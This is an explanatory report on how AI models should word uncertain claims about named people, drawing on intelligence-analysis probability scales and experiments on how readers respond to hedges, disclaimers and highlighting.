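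## Choosing the words and numbers

If an assistant decides to tell the housing officer about an uncertain conviction, it has to word the claim so that the officer infers roughly the right probability. Intelligence services have worked on this problem since the 1950s.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

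Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of terms. They began with eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they started again from the numbers and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The other three were "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%).

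They used "possible" only for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Kent's first rule was that writers must never modify the word, which ruled out phrases like "serious possibility". In his example, any of the ten horses in a race could possibly win, even one with three legs. By that standard, "Martin Hale possibly has a conviction" is true of almost any applicant, so the officer learns nothing from it.

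Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", thought the table gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers read loosely and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the words, and Kent admitted this. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey of analysts from the same year, found general agreement on "probable" and its near synonyms but much disagreement about other expressions.

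### The 1976 trial of percentages

By the 1970s, senior officials in the US Defense Department were complaining about phrases such as "it is believed". The department's Defense Intelligence Agency responded with a trial in January 1976. According to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* (2014), analysts gave each judgment a percentage for the probability that it was right and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. Samuel Wilson, soon to be the agency's director, thought that analysts could use numbers if weather forecasters could, which is where the paper's title comes from.

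The DIA then asked 750 readers for their opinion, and only 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. Readers who were enthusiastic may have been more likely to reply. In July 1976 the agency kept the percentages in one of its main products and dropped the letters.

The percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that. Marchio thinks one of the main reasons they ended was that the officials who had pushed for them left. Demand may also have been weak. Researchers interviewed 97 producers and users of intelligence for a 1977 study, and none of them mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. Some analysts in the trial worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement.

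Don Mathis, a DIA analyst at the time, told Marchio that the percentages also did not always work well because some analysts had too little training and the agency did not consistently track whether their judgments proved right. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the judgments an analyst rated 70% likely proved right about 70% of the time. The developer of an AI assistant is better placed to find out, because it can check thousands of answers.

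### The American and British scales

American intelligence agencies returned to the subject after wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. From 2005, their major estimates included a box explaining their vocabulary. "Might" meant that the analysts could not assess the likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" referred to something unlikely but serious enough to mention. An officer who read that an AI assistant "cannot rule out" a conviction would probably take the phrase as a much stronger hint that there was one.

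ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive known as ICD 203, contains the current American rules. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, which appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

| ICD 203 term | Range | UK term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
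| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
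| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British bands, unlike the American ones, have gaps between them. The gaps stop analysts from arguing over whether 79% is "likely" or "highly likely", but they leave some probabilities without a term. In the earlier example, a match on name, region and town made it 50% likely that the applicant was the convicted man, and the Yardstick has no term for exactly 50%. PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

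Other organisations define the same words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% to NATO, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. If an assistant wrote "likely" without a number, the officer would have to guess which range it meant, and might not know any of these definitions.

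The bands are also too wide for some decisions. The claim about Hale was about 58% likely to be true with an age match and 73% likely in the original version, but both are "likely" under ICD 203. The threshold for stating a claim whose potential harm is nine times its benefit was 90%. That falls inside "very likely", so an officer who reads "very likely" can't tell whether the claim met the threshold.

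ICD 203 has other rules that bear on claims about people:

- Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that Hale probably has a conviction" breaks this rule, and a reader could take it to mean anything from 60% to 95%.
- They should state what causes the uncertainty, such as old information, too little of it or a gap in what they know, and, where appropriate, what new evidence would change the judgment.
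- They should include information that identifies a person only when the analysis needs it, and follow procedures to prevent, find and correct errors in it.

The last rule is the most relevant to Hale's problem. The directive does not apply to information that is purely about law enforcement, so it would not cover a police record on its own, but its correction requirement is still a useful model. Careful wording does not help a man who has been wrongly identified if nobody can correct the claim.

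### The trouble with "confidence"

Likelihood is how probable it is that Hale has a conviction, and analytic confidence is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. The two are easy to separate in principle, but American agencies have argued about analytic confidence for years. According to a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024, the 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to give confidence levels but did not define them. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria. All gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

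Senior readers were confused, especially when one sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. This led to the rule against combining them, which began as guidance in 2013 and became part of the 2015 directive. The paper reports that the confusion continued. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. The paper's options are to improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

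But the two judgments rest on the same facts. The paper gives an invented example in which analysts write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this. It calls the pairing nonsensical, since weak evidence should have kept the analysts from writing "almost certainly". Likewise, if the only source for Hale's conviction is an anonymous forum post, the conviction itself is less probable, and a separate "low confidence" label may lead the officer to discount the claim twice.

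PHIA defines analytic confidence as the soundness and stability of the basis for a judgment, but a judgment can be sound without being stable. The 20% chance that the applicant is the convicted one of the five Martin Hales is sound if the count is right, but unstable because a full date of birth would move it to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. It is hard to say whether an assistant should call this high or low confidence. British analysts also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The officer would learn far more from "the report gives no date of birth, and four other men in the region have this name" than from any of the three confidence levels.

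### How readers interpret the words

A standard vocabulary helps only if readers share it. In the largest test, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues), almost 11,000 people in 25 samples, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, read eight sentences from IPCC reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants estimated the probability it conveyed. The IPCC uses "very likely", for example, to mean more than 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample read the statements as closer to 50% than the scientists intended.

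Part of the problem is how the IPCC defined its terms. Ho, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel based new ranges on how Americans in the study used the four phrases in daily life, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. The new ranges still missed more than half of the answers, and no set of ranges could match everyone, because people disagree about what the phrases mean. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* concludes that each person uses such words fairly consistently, though some studies dispute this. It also concludes that one person's "likely" may start at 50% and another's at 75%.

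The best evidence on the intelligence terms comes from *Verbal probabilities* (2019), in which Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could see the word's percentage range by hovering over it, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of the probability they thought the writers meant.

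Wintle and colleagues scored how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the score is 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, pointed out that this is unfair to precise readers. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official range of 55–80% but scores only 60%. They rescored the data by the share of the reader's range that lies inside the official one, which gives that reader 100%.

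| What readers saw | Overlap, original score | Overlap, rescored | Best estimate within the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on moving the mouse | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

How badly the words do depends on the measure, but brackets do much better on all three. The link and the pop-up helped little because most people ignored them. Only 47% of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. Wintle and colleagues note that readers in one of the IPCC studies opened the table only one time in eight. An assistant that defines "likely" on a help page should therefore assume the officer will never see the definition.

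People's best estimates varied much more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely", with standard deviations of about 21 points compared with 13. When an assistant can phrase a claim either way, it should probably state the more probable side. For example, "the convicted man is likely (80%) to be someone else" should be clearer than the equivalent "the applicant is unlikely (20%) to be the convicted man".

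### Adding a number

Numerical probabilities may not need words alongside them. In *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both. Numbers and the combination both worked better than words alone, but the combination worked no better than numbers alone.

There are still reasons to keep the words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a study in several countries, found that a verbal warning had roughly twice the effect of a numerical one on how uncertain people thought a statistic was. An officer may therefore notice the doubt sooner from a word and learn its size from the number. But Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) found that people pass on uncertainty more accurately when they receive it in numbers. That matters if the officer has to brief a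 manager who will decide without seeing the answer.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. An assistant could describe a 25% chance as "there is some possibility that the record is his", which sounds like a reason to refuse a tenancy, or as "it is doubtful that the record is his", which sounds like a reason to grant it. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it was effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though other participants had given the two phrases the same probability.

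This gives anyone with an interest in the decision a reason to prefer words. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that people used language strategically when they had an incentive to persuade readers. For example, a tenant-screening company may want its reports to seem worth paying for, and "possible criminal history" does that better than "20%".

The objection about false precision is partly right here. The 73% for Hale is the product of three rough guesses of 90%, and if each were 85% the result would be 61%. An assistant can reduce this problem by giving a range or a round number. Budescu recommends printing the standard range beside the word and narrowing it when the evidence allows. People may also become less resistant to numbers with experience. A Canadian intelligence unit that printed scores such as "very unlikely (1/10)" from 2004 to 2011 met opposition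 at first, but its staff got used to them.

The results for brackets need some caution, though, because readers who see "likely (55–80%)" and are then asked what "likely" means can simply copy the numbers. The experiments show that people can read and report a probability, which is necessary but not sufficient for heeding it. Wintle and colleagues also found that people who were better with numbers agreed more with the official ranges, so the officers who most need help may benefit least.

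### When the uncertain claim is an accusation

Most of these studies used statements about climate or world affairs. A probability word can mean something different in an accusation, because readers consider what the statement is about and why someone might have softened it.

"Possible" is very vague. According to a review of human studies by Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take it to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. In a 2006 experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, they gave it a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. If the same is true of crimes, the hedge will protect people less against more damaging accusations, because "possibly convicted of a sexual offence" will sound more probable than "possibly convicted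 of fare dodging" on identical evidence.

People also read probability words as lower when the event is rare, which works in the opposite direction because serious crimes are rarer than minor ones. The experiment on deafness and insomnia excluded this effect by keeping the frequencies equal. In real accusations the two effects may partly cancel out, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the reader is thinking about how rare the crime is or how bad it would be to house someone who had committed it.

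One explanation for the severity effect is that people soften bad news, so a listener who hears "you possibly have a serious illness" may suspect that the speaker is fairly sure and trying to be kind. Suppose the officer thinks that half of all speakers who say "possibly" mean about 30%, and the other half are 95% sure but polite. The officer would then infer a probability of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 95%, or about 63%, which is more than double what the first group meant.

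Ulmer and colleagues suggest that users may intuitively assume language models have the same motives as people. Many assistants also write politely, which could encourage users to read their hedges as tact. Giving a number or a reason makes that reading less likely. For example, "The report gives no middle name, so it may be about another Martin Hale" is hard to mistake for kindness because it identifies a specific missing detail that the officer can try to find.

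Weak evidence can also be misread as evidence for the opposite, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Evidence that is more likely to appear if a claim is true than if it is false should make the claim more probable. But a reader who is given only a weak argument may assume it is the best one available and conclude that the claim is probably false. In the example of the five Martin Hales, learning that the applicant lives in the convicted man's town raised the chance of a match from 20% to 50%. If the assistant called this "weak evidence that he is the same man", the officer might think a match less likely than before.

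That mistake favours the applicant, but the same effect can hurt him when the weak evidence is on his side. If an article gives a slightly different age, an assistant might write that there is "limited evidence that the convicted man is a different Martin Hale". The officer could take this as a failed attempt to clear him. The assistant would do better to give the updated probability, or to report both ages and let the officer compare them with the form. Kent noticed a related problem with low probabilities. He thought a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" would sound much more negative than the analyst intended.

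### Naming a source and stating a doubt

Some hedges name a source, such as "according to the local newspaper", and others express doubt, such as "possibly". Assistants often use the first kind when they need the second.

"According to the local newspaper, a court convicted Martin Hale of fraud" is true if the newspaper printed it, even if the newspaper was wrong or the convicted man was a different Martin Hale. The assistant has told the officer where the claim comes from but not whether to believe it. The attribution is useful if the officer knows the newspaper and can find the article, but much less useful if the source is "reports" or "online sources". Kent singled out "reportedly" as the most serious example of an analyst avoiding a judgment, because the word alone "carries no evaluative weight whatsoever". Analysts handle reports that range from almost certainly true to almost certainly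 nonsense, and "reportedly" could describe any of them.

He had similar complaints about "apparently", "seems" and "suggests", since writers rarely explain to whom something seems so, or why. These words are even harder to interpret in an AI answer. "Hale appears to have a conviction" could mean that the assistant found a court record, found a rumour, or found nothing and answered from memory.

Readers may also not take an attribution as a sign of doubt. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues described earlier, participants who heard accusations introduced with "people say" judged the accused almost as harshly as those who heard accusations stated as fact. Naming a newspaper could even make a claim more convincing. The officer needs both the source and the doubt, for example: "A local newspaper reported in 2019 that a court had convicted a Martin Hale of fraud. I can't tell whether he is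 the applicant, because the report gives only a name and a county."

Adding more hedges does not make a probability clearer. Kent calculated that if "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, "we believe it is likely" would mean about 56% (75% of 75%), although the writer almost always means 75%. Readers tend to make a different error by averaging the probability terms in a statement, according to research cited by Duan and colleagues.

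That habit misleads readers when an assistant hedges each of its doubts separately. The assistant might write "very likely" about the man's identity, the report's accuracy and its own reading of the report. If each "very likely" means 90%, a reader who averages them will think the whole claim is 90% likely, when the real figure is the 73% worked out earlier. The assistant should multiply the probabilities itself and give one probability for the whole claim, followed by the main reason for doubt.

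### What the words mean to a language model

Even a perfect scale would not help if the model used the words in its own way. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

On the whole, the models did well. They ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed almost perfectly with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%, slightly below the human figure in Ulmer and colleagues' review. People's answers for this word also tend to cluster near either zero or 50%, so the average describes few readers.

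The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people did for most of the other words, such as "unlikely" and "improbable". So if a model writes "unlikely", the officer may assume a lower probability than the model would give. The human averages come from studies conducted long before these models existed, so some of the gap could be due to a change in how people use the words.

In a second test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. A company that runs a cheap model may get hedges that hardly match the model's own numbers.

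But a model can define a word correctly and still use it badly. Duan and colleagues compared the value people give each hedge with the value calculated from a model's past answers. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" had a value of 36%, compared with 85% for people, and "almost certain" had a value of 68%, compared with 92%. "Likely" had a value of zero, which can't be right in general and suggests that the model used the word in very few of the test answers. Several phrases also had identical scores. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the individual figures are too rough to use, but they show why asking a model what "very likely" means is a poor way to check whether it uses the phrase reliably.

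Models also interpret hedges in the newspaper reports and web pages they summarise. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and others, who found that models interpret the same probability word as a higher probability when they already treat the statement as true, and that this effect is much stronger in models than in people. If a model has wrongly associated a Martin Hale with fraud, it might interpret a reporter's "possibly" as more likely than the reporter meant, and the officer would see only the model's rewording.

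The safest design is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, choose the word that expresses a probability. The system can estimate the probability by the methods described earlier and correct it with records of past answers. The software then looks up the matching term and prints the number beside it, so each term always stands for the same range. The model writes the explanation.

### What an untrained reader can use

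An intelligence official reads estimates every week, may have had training in the vocabulary, and can ask the analyst what a phrase means, as the State Department official asked Kent. The housing officer may use an assistant once a month and see one sentence about each applicant. Wording that takes practice to interpret, such as a confidence level or the difference between "likely" and "very likely" without a number, is therefore unlikely to work. Experienced officials could not agree on what "moderate confidence" meant even after years of guidance, so an assistant probably can't teach it to a landlord.

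The parts of the standards that readers understand without training, such as a number in brackets or a plain statement of what is missing, transfer well. The rule against combining likelihood and confidence also helps, because it leads to short sentences with one judgment each. Kent's separation of facts from estimates is useful for the same reason. "A newspaper reported a conviction" is a fact about the newspaper, "the man is probably the applicant" is an estimate, and the officer can check each in a different way.

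Intelligence reports and AI answers about named people also differ in who gets hurt. Under ICD 203, analysts should give every judgment that would be useful to their readers and should not avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong. That suits a government that has to prepare for an invasion, and Kent hoped that an unadorned "possible" would prompt his readers to make contingency plans. But a landlord who reads about a possible problem with an applicant will usually choose another tenant, which harms the applicant, so an assistant should not copy the analysts' practice of mentioning every serious possibility.

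Intelligence analysts also write mostly about things that nobody can look up, such as another government's plans. Records usually show whether a person such as Martin Hale has a conviction, and the law may let the officer check them. An estimate of 73% is the best available answer to some questions about a foreign army, but for a housing application it should usually lead to a request for a date of birth or an official check. The assistant should put that step next to the number, because an officer who sees only "73%" may treat it as high enough to act on.

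## Whether hedged AI answers change what readers do

Even if the assistant words its doubt about Martin Hale's conviction well, the housing officer may read the hedge, understand it and still turn him down. Researchers have studied this by showing people AI answers with and without warnings and recording what they do next.

### "I'm not sure, but"

The experiment usually cited on this question is in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In it, 404 American crowd workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that few lay people would know the answers and a quick search would not settle them. Most participants saw answers, with links to sources, presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The answers were lightly edited output from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong.

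Some of these participants saw AI answers without hedges. Others saw a hedge on half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A comparison group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
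| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges lowered readers' agreement with the AI's answers by about 6 percentage points and raised readers' accuracy by about 9. The effects of impersonal hedges were roughly half as large and could be due to chance.

First-person hedges reduced overreliance on the AI but didn't eliminate it. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 65% of the time without AI, 52% when the AI's answer began with a first-person hedge, and 33% when it had no hedge.

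Kim and colleagues also placed the hedges at random, as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges could therefore help only by making people more careful, and they seem to have done so. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

In the impersonal group, a hedge cut agreement with the answer it was attached to from 84.7% to 70.9%. In the first-person group, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not statistically significant, possibly because "I'm not sure" made people doubt the whole system. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, readers in the first-person group got 44% right, compared with 33% in the impersonal group. They were also less willing to use the system in future, and more of them attributed the hedges to the AI's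 limitations. The impersonal hedges seem to have cast doubt mainly on the answers they were attached to, which is the effect hedges should have if most of an assistant's answers are good.

This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, "the report gives no date of birth" should work better over time than "I'm not sure", because it gives the officer a reason to doubt that claim without casting doubt on later ones.

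Making half of the answers wrong also makes random hedging look more useful than it would be with a more accurate assistant. Impersonal hedges raised readers' accuracy from 33% to 48% when the answer was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the answer was right. In the earlier example, only 20 of an assistant's 100 answers about applicants were wrong. If it hedged all 100 and the officers reacted the same way, they would make about 3 more correct decisions on the wrong answers and about 9 fewer on the right ones. That would still be worthwhile if a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good. But officers may start to ignore hedges if they find that most hedged claims are true.

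### Doubting an answer without a better one

Other experiments found that people can understand a hedge and still make no better decisions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), about 300 people read three models' explanations of their answers to exam-style and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

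Readers could barely tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. On the AUROC measure, where 50% is chance, readers scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%. That confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers to doubt, but the models' ordinary explanations did not convey it. On the exam questions, readers also mostly overestimated how often the models were right.

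Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", at three different lengths. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. So when an assistant explains its doubts about Martin Hale, four sentences on the weaknesses of the evidence may make the conviction seem more likely than one sentence would.

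The researchers then selected the cases in which the strength of the hedge matched the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, in the experiments where people also answered the exam questions themselves, their answers were no more accurate. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

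These readers could rely only on their own knowledge if they doubted the AI's answer, and most of the questions were too hard for them. The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could open the links or search the web. This is probably one of the main reasons hedges improved decisions in that experiment but only beliefs in the other. The housing officer has better ways to check the AI's answer than most participants did, because they have the application form and can telephone the applicant.

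In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to find information, participants who trusted the chatbot more did worse when its answer was wrong, and those who knew more about chatbots did better. The officers who most need a hedge may therefore benefit least from it, because they trust the chatbot and know little about how chatbots work.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

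*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for identity uncertainty. In its puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern, so "the pink spiral piece" may fit more than one of them. The officer has the same problem, since "Martin Hale" may fit more than one man and the officer cannot see which one the assistant has chosen.

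In the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges from the point of view of the person giving instructions. They said whether they would accept the AI's move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
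| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 30% | 65% |

With only the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The AI often described its chosen piece vaguely, and sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its message gave little sign of whether it had understood the instruction. A precise description of the piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right ones. The equivalent for the officer would be "the convicted man was 43, lived in another town and had the middle name James". The result supports showing the details of a match even when the assistant cannot estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

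Well-placed hedges helped further, but Poelitz and colleagues placed them using the answer key, which no assistant has, so every hedge marked a real error. In the more realistic version, the system added a hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were spread widely enough. Compared with the description alone, these hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by only 7 points and of right moves by more than 18. People took the hedges seriously, even though the model's uncertainty in these exchanges was no better than chance at identifying its errors.

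Further tests with three models, including GPT-5.5, suggest why. Vaguer instructions increased both the models' mistakes and their uncertainty. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' uncertainty. Often a model moved its confidence from the right piece to a lookalike. An assistant that finds the wrong Martin Hale could fail to hedge for the same reason.

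Clarification requests from the models were also rare. When the pieces were shown as images, the rate ranged from 3.5% of instructions for GPT-4.1 to 16.7% for GPT-5.

The experiment involved puzzle pieces rather than claims about people, and the participants were judging recordings. Models also do better on ordinary factual questions. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the AUROC of their confidence usually falls between 70% and 85% on such questions, which is still well short of perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its right ones. If the model hedged those answers instead, more than half of its true claims would carry a hedge.

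Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that measured AI Overviews, found that expressing a medium level of uncertainty worked better than expressing a high or low level. Readers may miss a very weak hedge, and a very strong one may lead them to ignore an answer that is probably right.

### General disclaimers

There are few good experiments on general notices such as "AI can make mistakes", and the results are not encouraging.

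*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to AI answers in a 400-person experiment using logic problems and numerical estimates: adding a fixed disclaimer modelled on ChatGPT's, highlighting uncertain text, and replacing the direct answer with advice from which readers had to work it out. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, reports that these changes reduced overreliance in some versions of the experiment but generally did not lead people to rely on the AI more appropriately. Presumably they made people reject good advice as well as bad.

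In a small study, *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages with no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small print at the end, a disclaimer in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. But this measure is hard to trust, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 for those who saw one.

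Some of Todkar's participants said a disclaimer made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits, and it made at least one more confident in the information. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants suggested that the hedges were there to make the system look thoughtful or protect it from blame. Readers who interpret a warning in either way have little reason to check the claim. These comments come from a handful of people, so they don't show how common such reactions are.

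People may prefer notices that tell them what to do. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) gave low ratings to vague phrases about mistakes and higher ratings to advice such as "double-check for accuracy". This preference makes sense because most regular users already know that AI makes mistakes, though people may not follow a notice they like. An assistant could be more specific by telling the officer to compare the year of birth in the article with the one on the form.

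None of these studies shows what happens when the same notice appears every day. Participants in the larger experiments typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on the task and saw a few warnings. A letting agent might see the same line under thousands of answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* acknowledges that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect with long use. If so, the experiments probably overestimate how well disclaimers work, and they could also overestimate the effect of a hedge that appears on most answers.

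### Scores and coloured highlighting

An answer about a person usually contains several claims, so designers may want to show which are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions much like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and again half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red. A control group saw the answer alone.

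| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words shaded | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No format significantly improved accuracy. Shading the uncertain words increased agreement with the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. Readers may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed. If so, shading could mislead the officer. A model that has found a clear report about the wrong Martin Hale could assign high confidence to every word in "Martin Hale was convicted of fraud", and the whole sentence would be unshaded.

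The single score did not make people agree with the AI less, but it made them less confident in their own answers. The research on probability words showed that people can read a number accurately when it appears beside the claim, but this result suggests that they may not know how to use it.

The diagram had a different drawback. People who saw it ran their own web search for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the control group, and opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram gave people enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Searching less would be fine if the scores were reliable, but the researchers deliberately did not pick answers for the quality of their scores, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

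*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found that highlighting possible errors helped people use AI search more accurately. In the first experiment, people compared products using either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those using the AI tool worked faster and decided about as accurately when it was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In the second experiment, some users saw colours marking information that might be wrong. They noticed many more of the errors and made more accurate decisions.

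The tasks may explain the difference. A product comparison depends on a few separate facts, so a shopper who sees one of them coloured knows exactly what to look up. In a medical answer, the doubt may be about whether the whole argument is right, and a shaded word doesn't show the reader what to check. An answer about Martin Hale could raise either kind of doubt. Shading "2019" would prompt a useful check of the date, but shading single words cannot show that two accurate sentences are about different men.

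### Hiding the doubtful parts

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared highlighting doubtful claims with leaving them out. Of the experiments in this group, it used the material closest to the officer's question, because the answers were biographies of real people. In the study, 148 IBM employees played the part of a journalist. Each read four short biographies by ChatGPT and judged after each one whether a particular statement about the person was correct. They could check the person's Wikipedia page. On average, 43% of the facts in the biographies were wrong.

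| What happened to the wrong facts | Correct judgments | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 58% |
| Orange highlighting | 66% | 37% |
| Nothing, but blue highlighting on the correct facts | 78% | 60% |
| Removed, with "[..]" in their place | 86% | 59% |
| Replaced with something vaguer | 90% | 56% |

People did significantly worse with orange highlighting than when the system removed the wrong facts or made them vague. The differences from the unmarked version were too small for a firm conclusion. People who saw orange highlighting also opened the Wikipedia page least often. That difference could be due to chance, but Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram had a similar effect. Some people may therefore treat a display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

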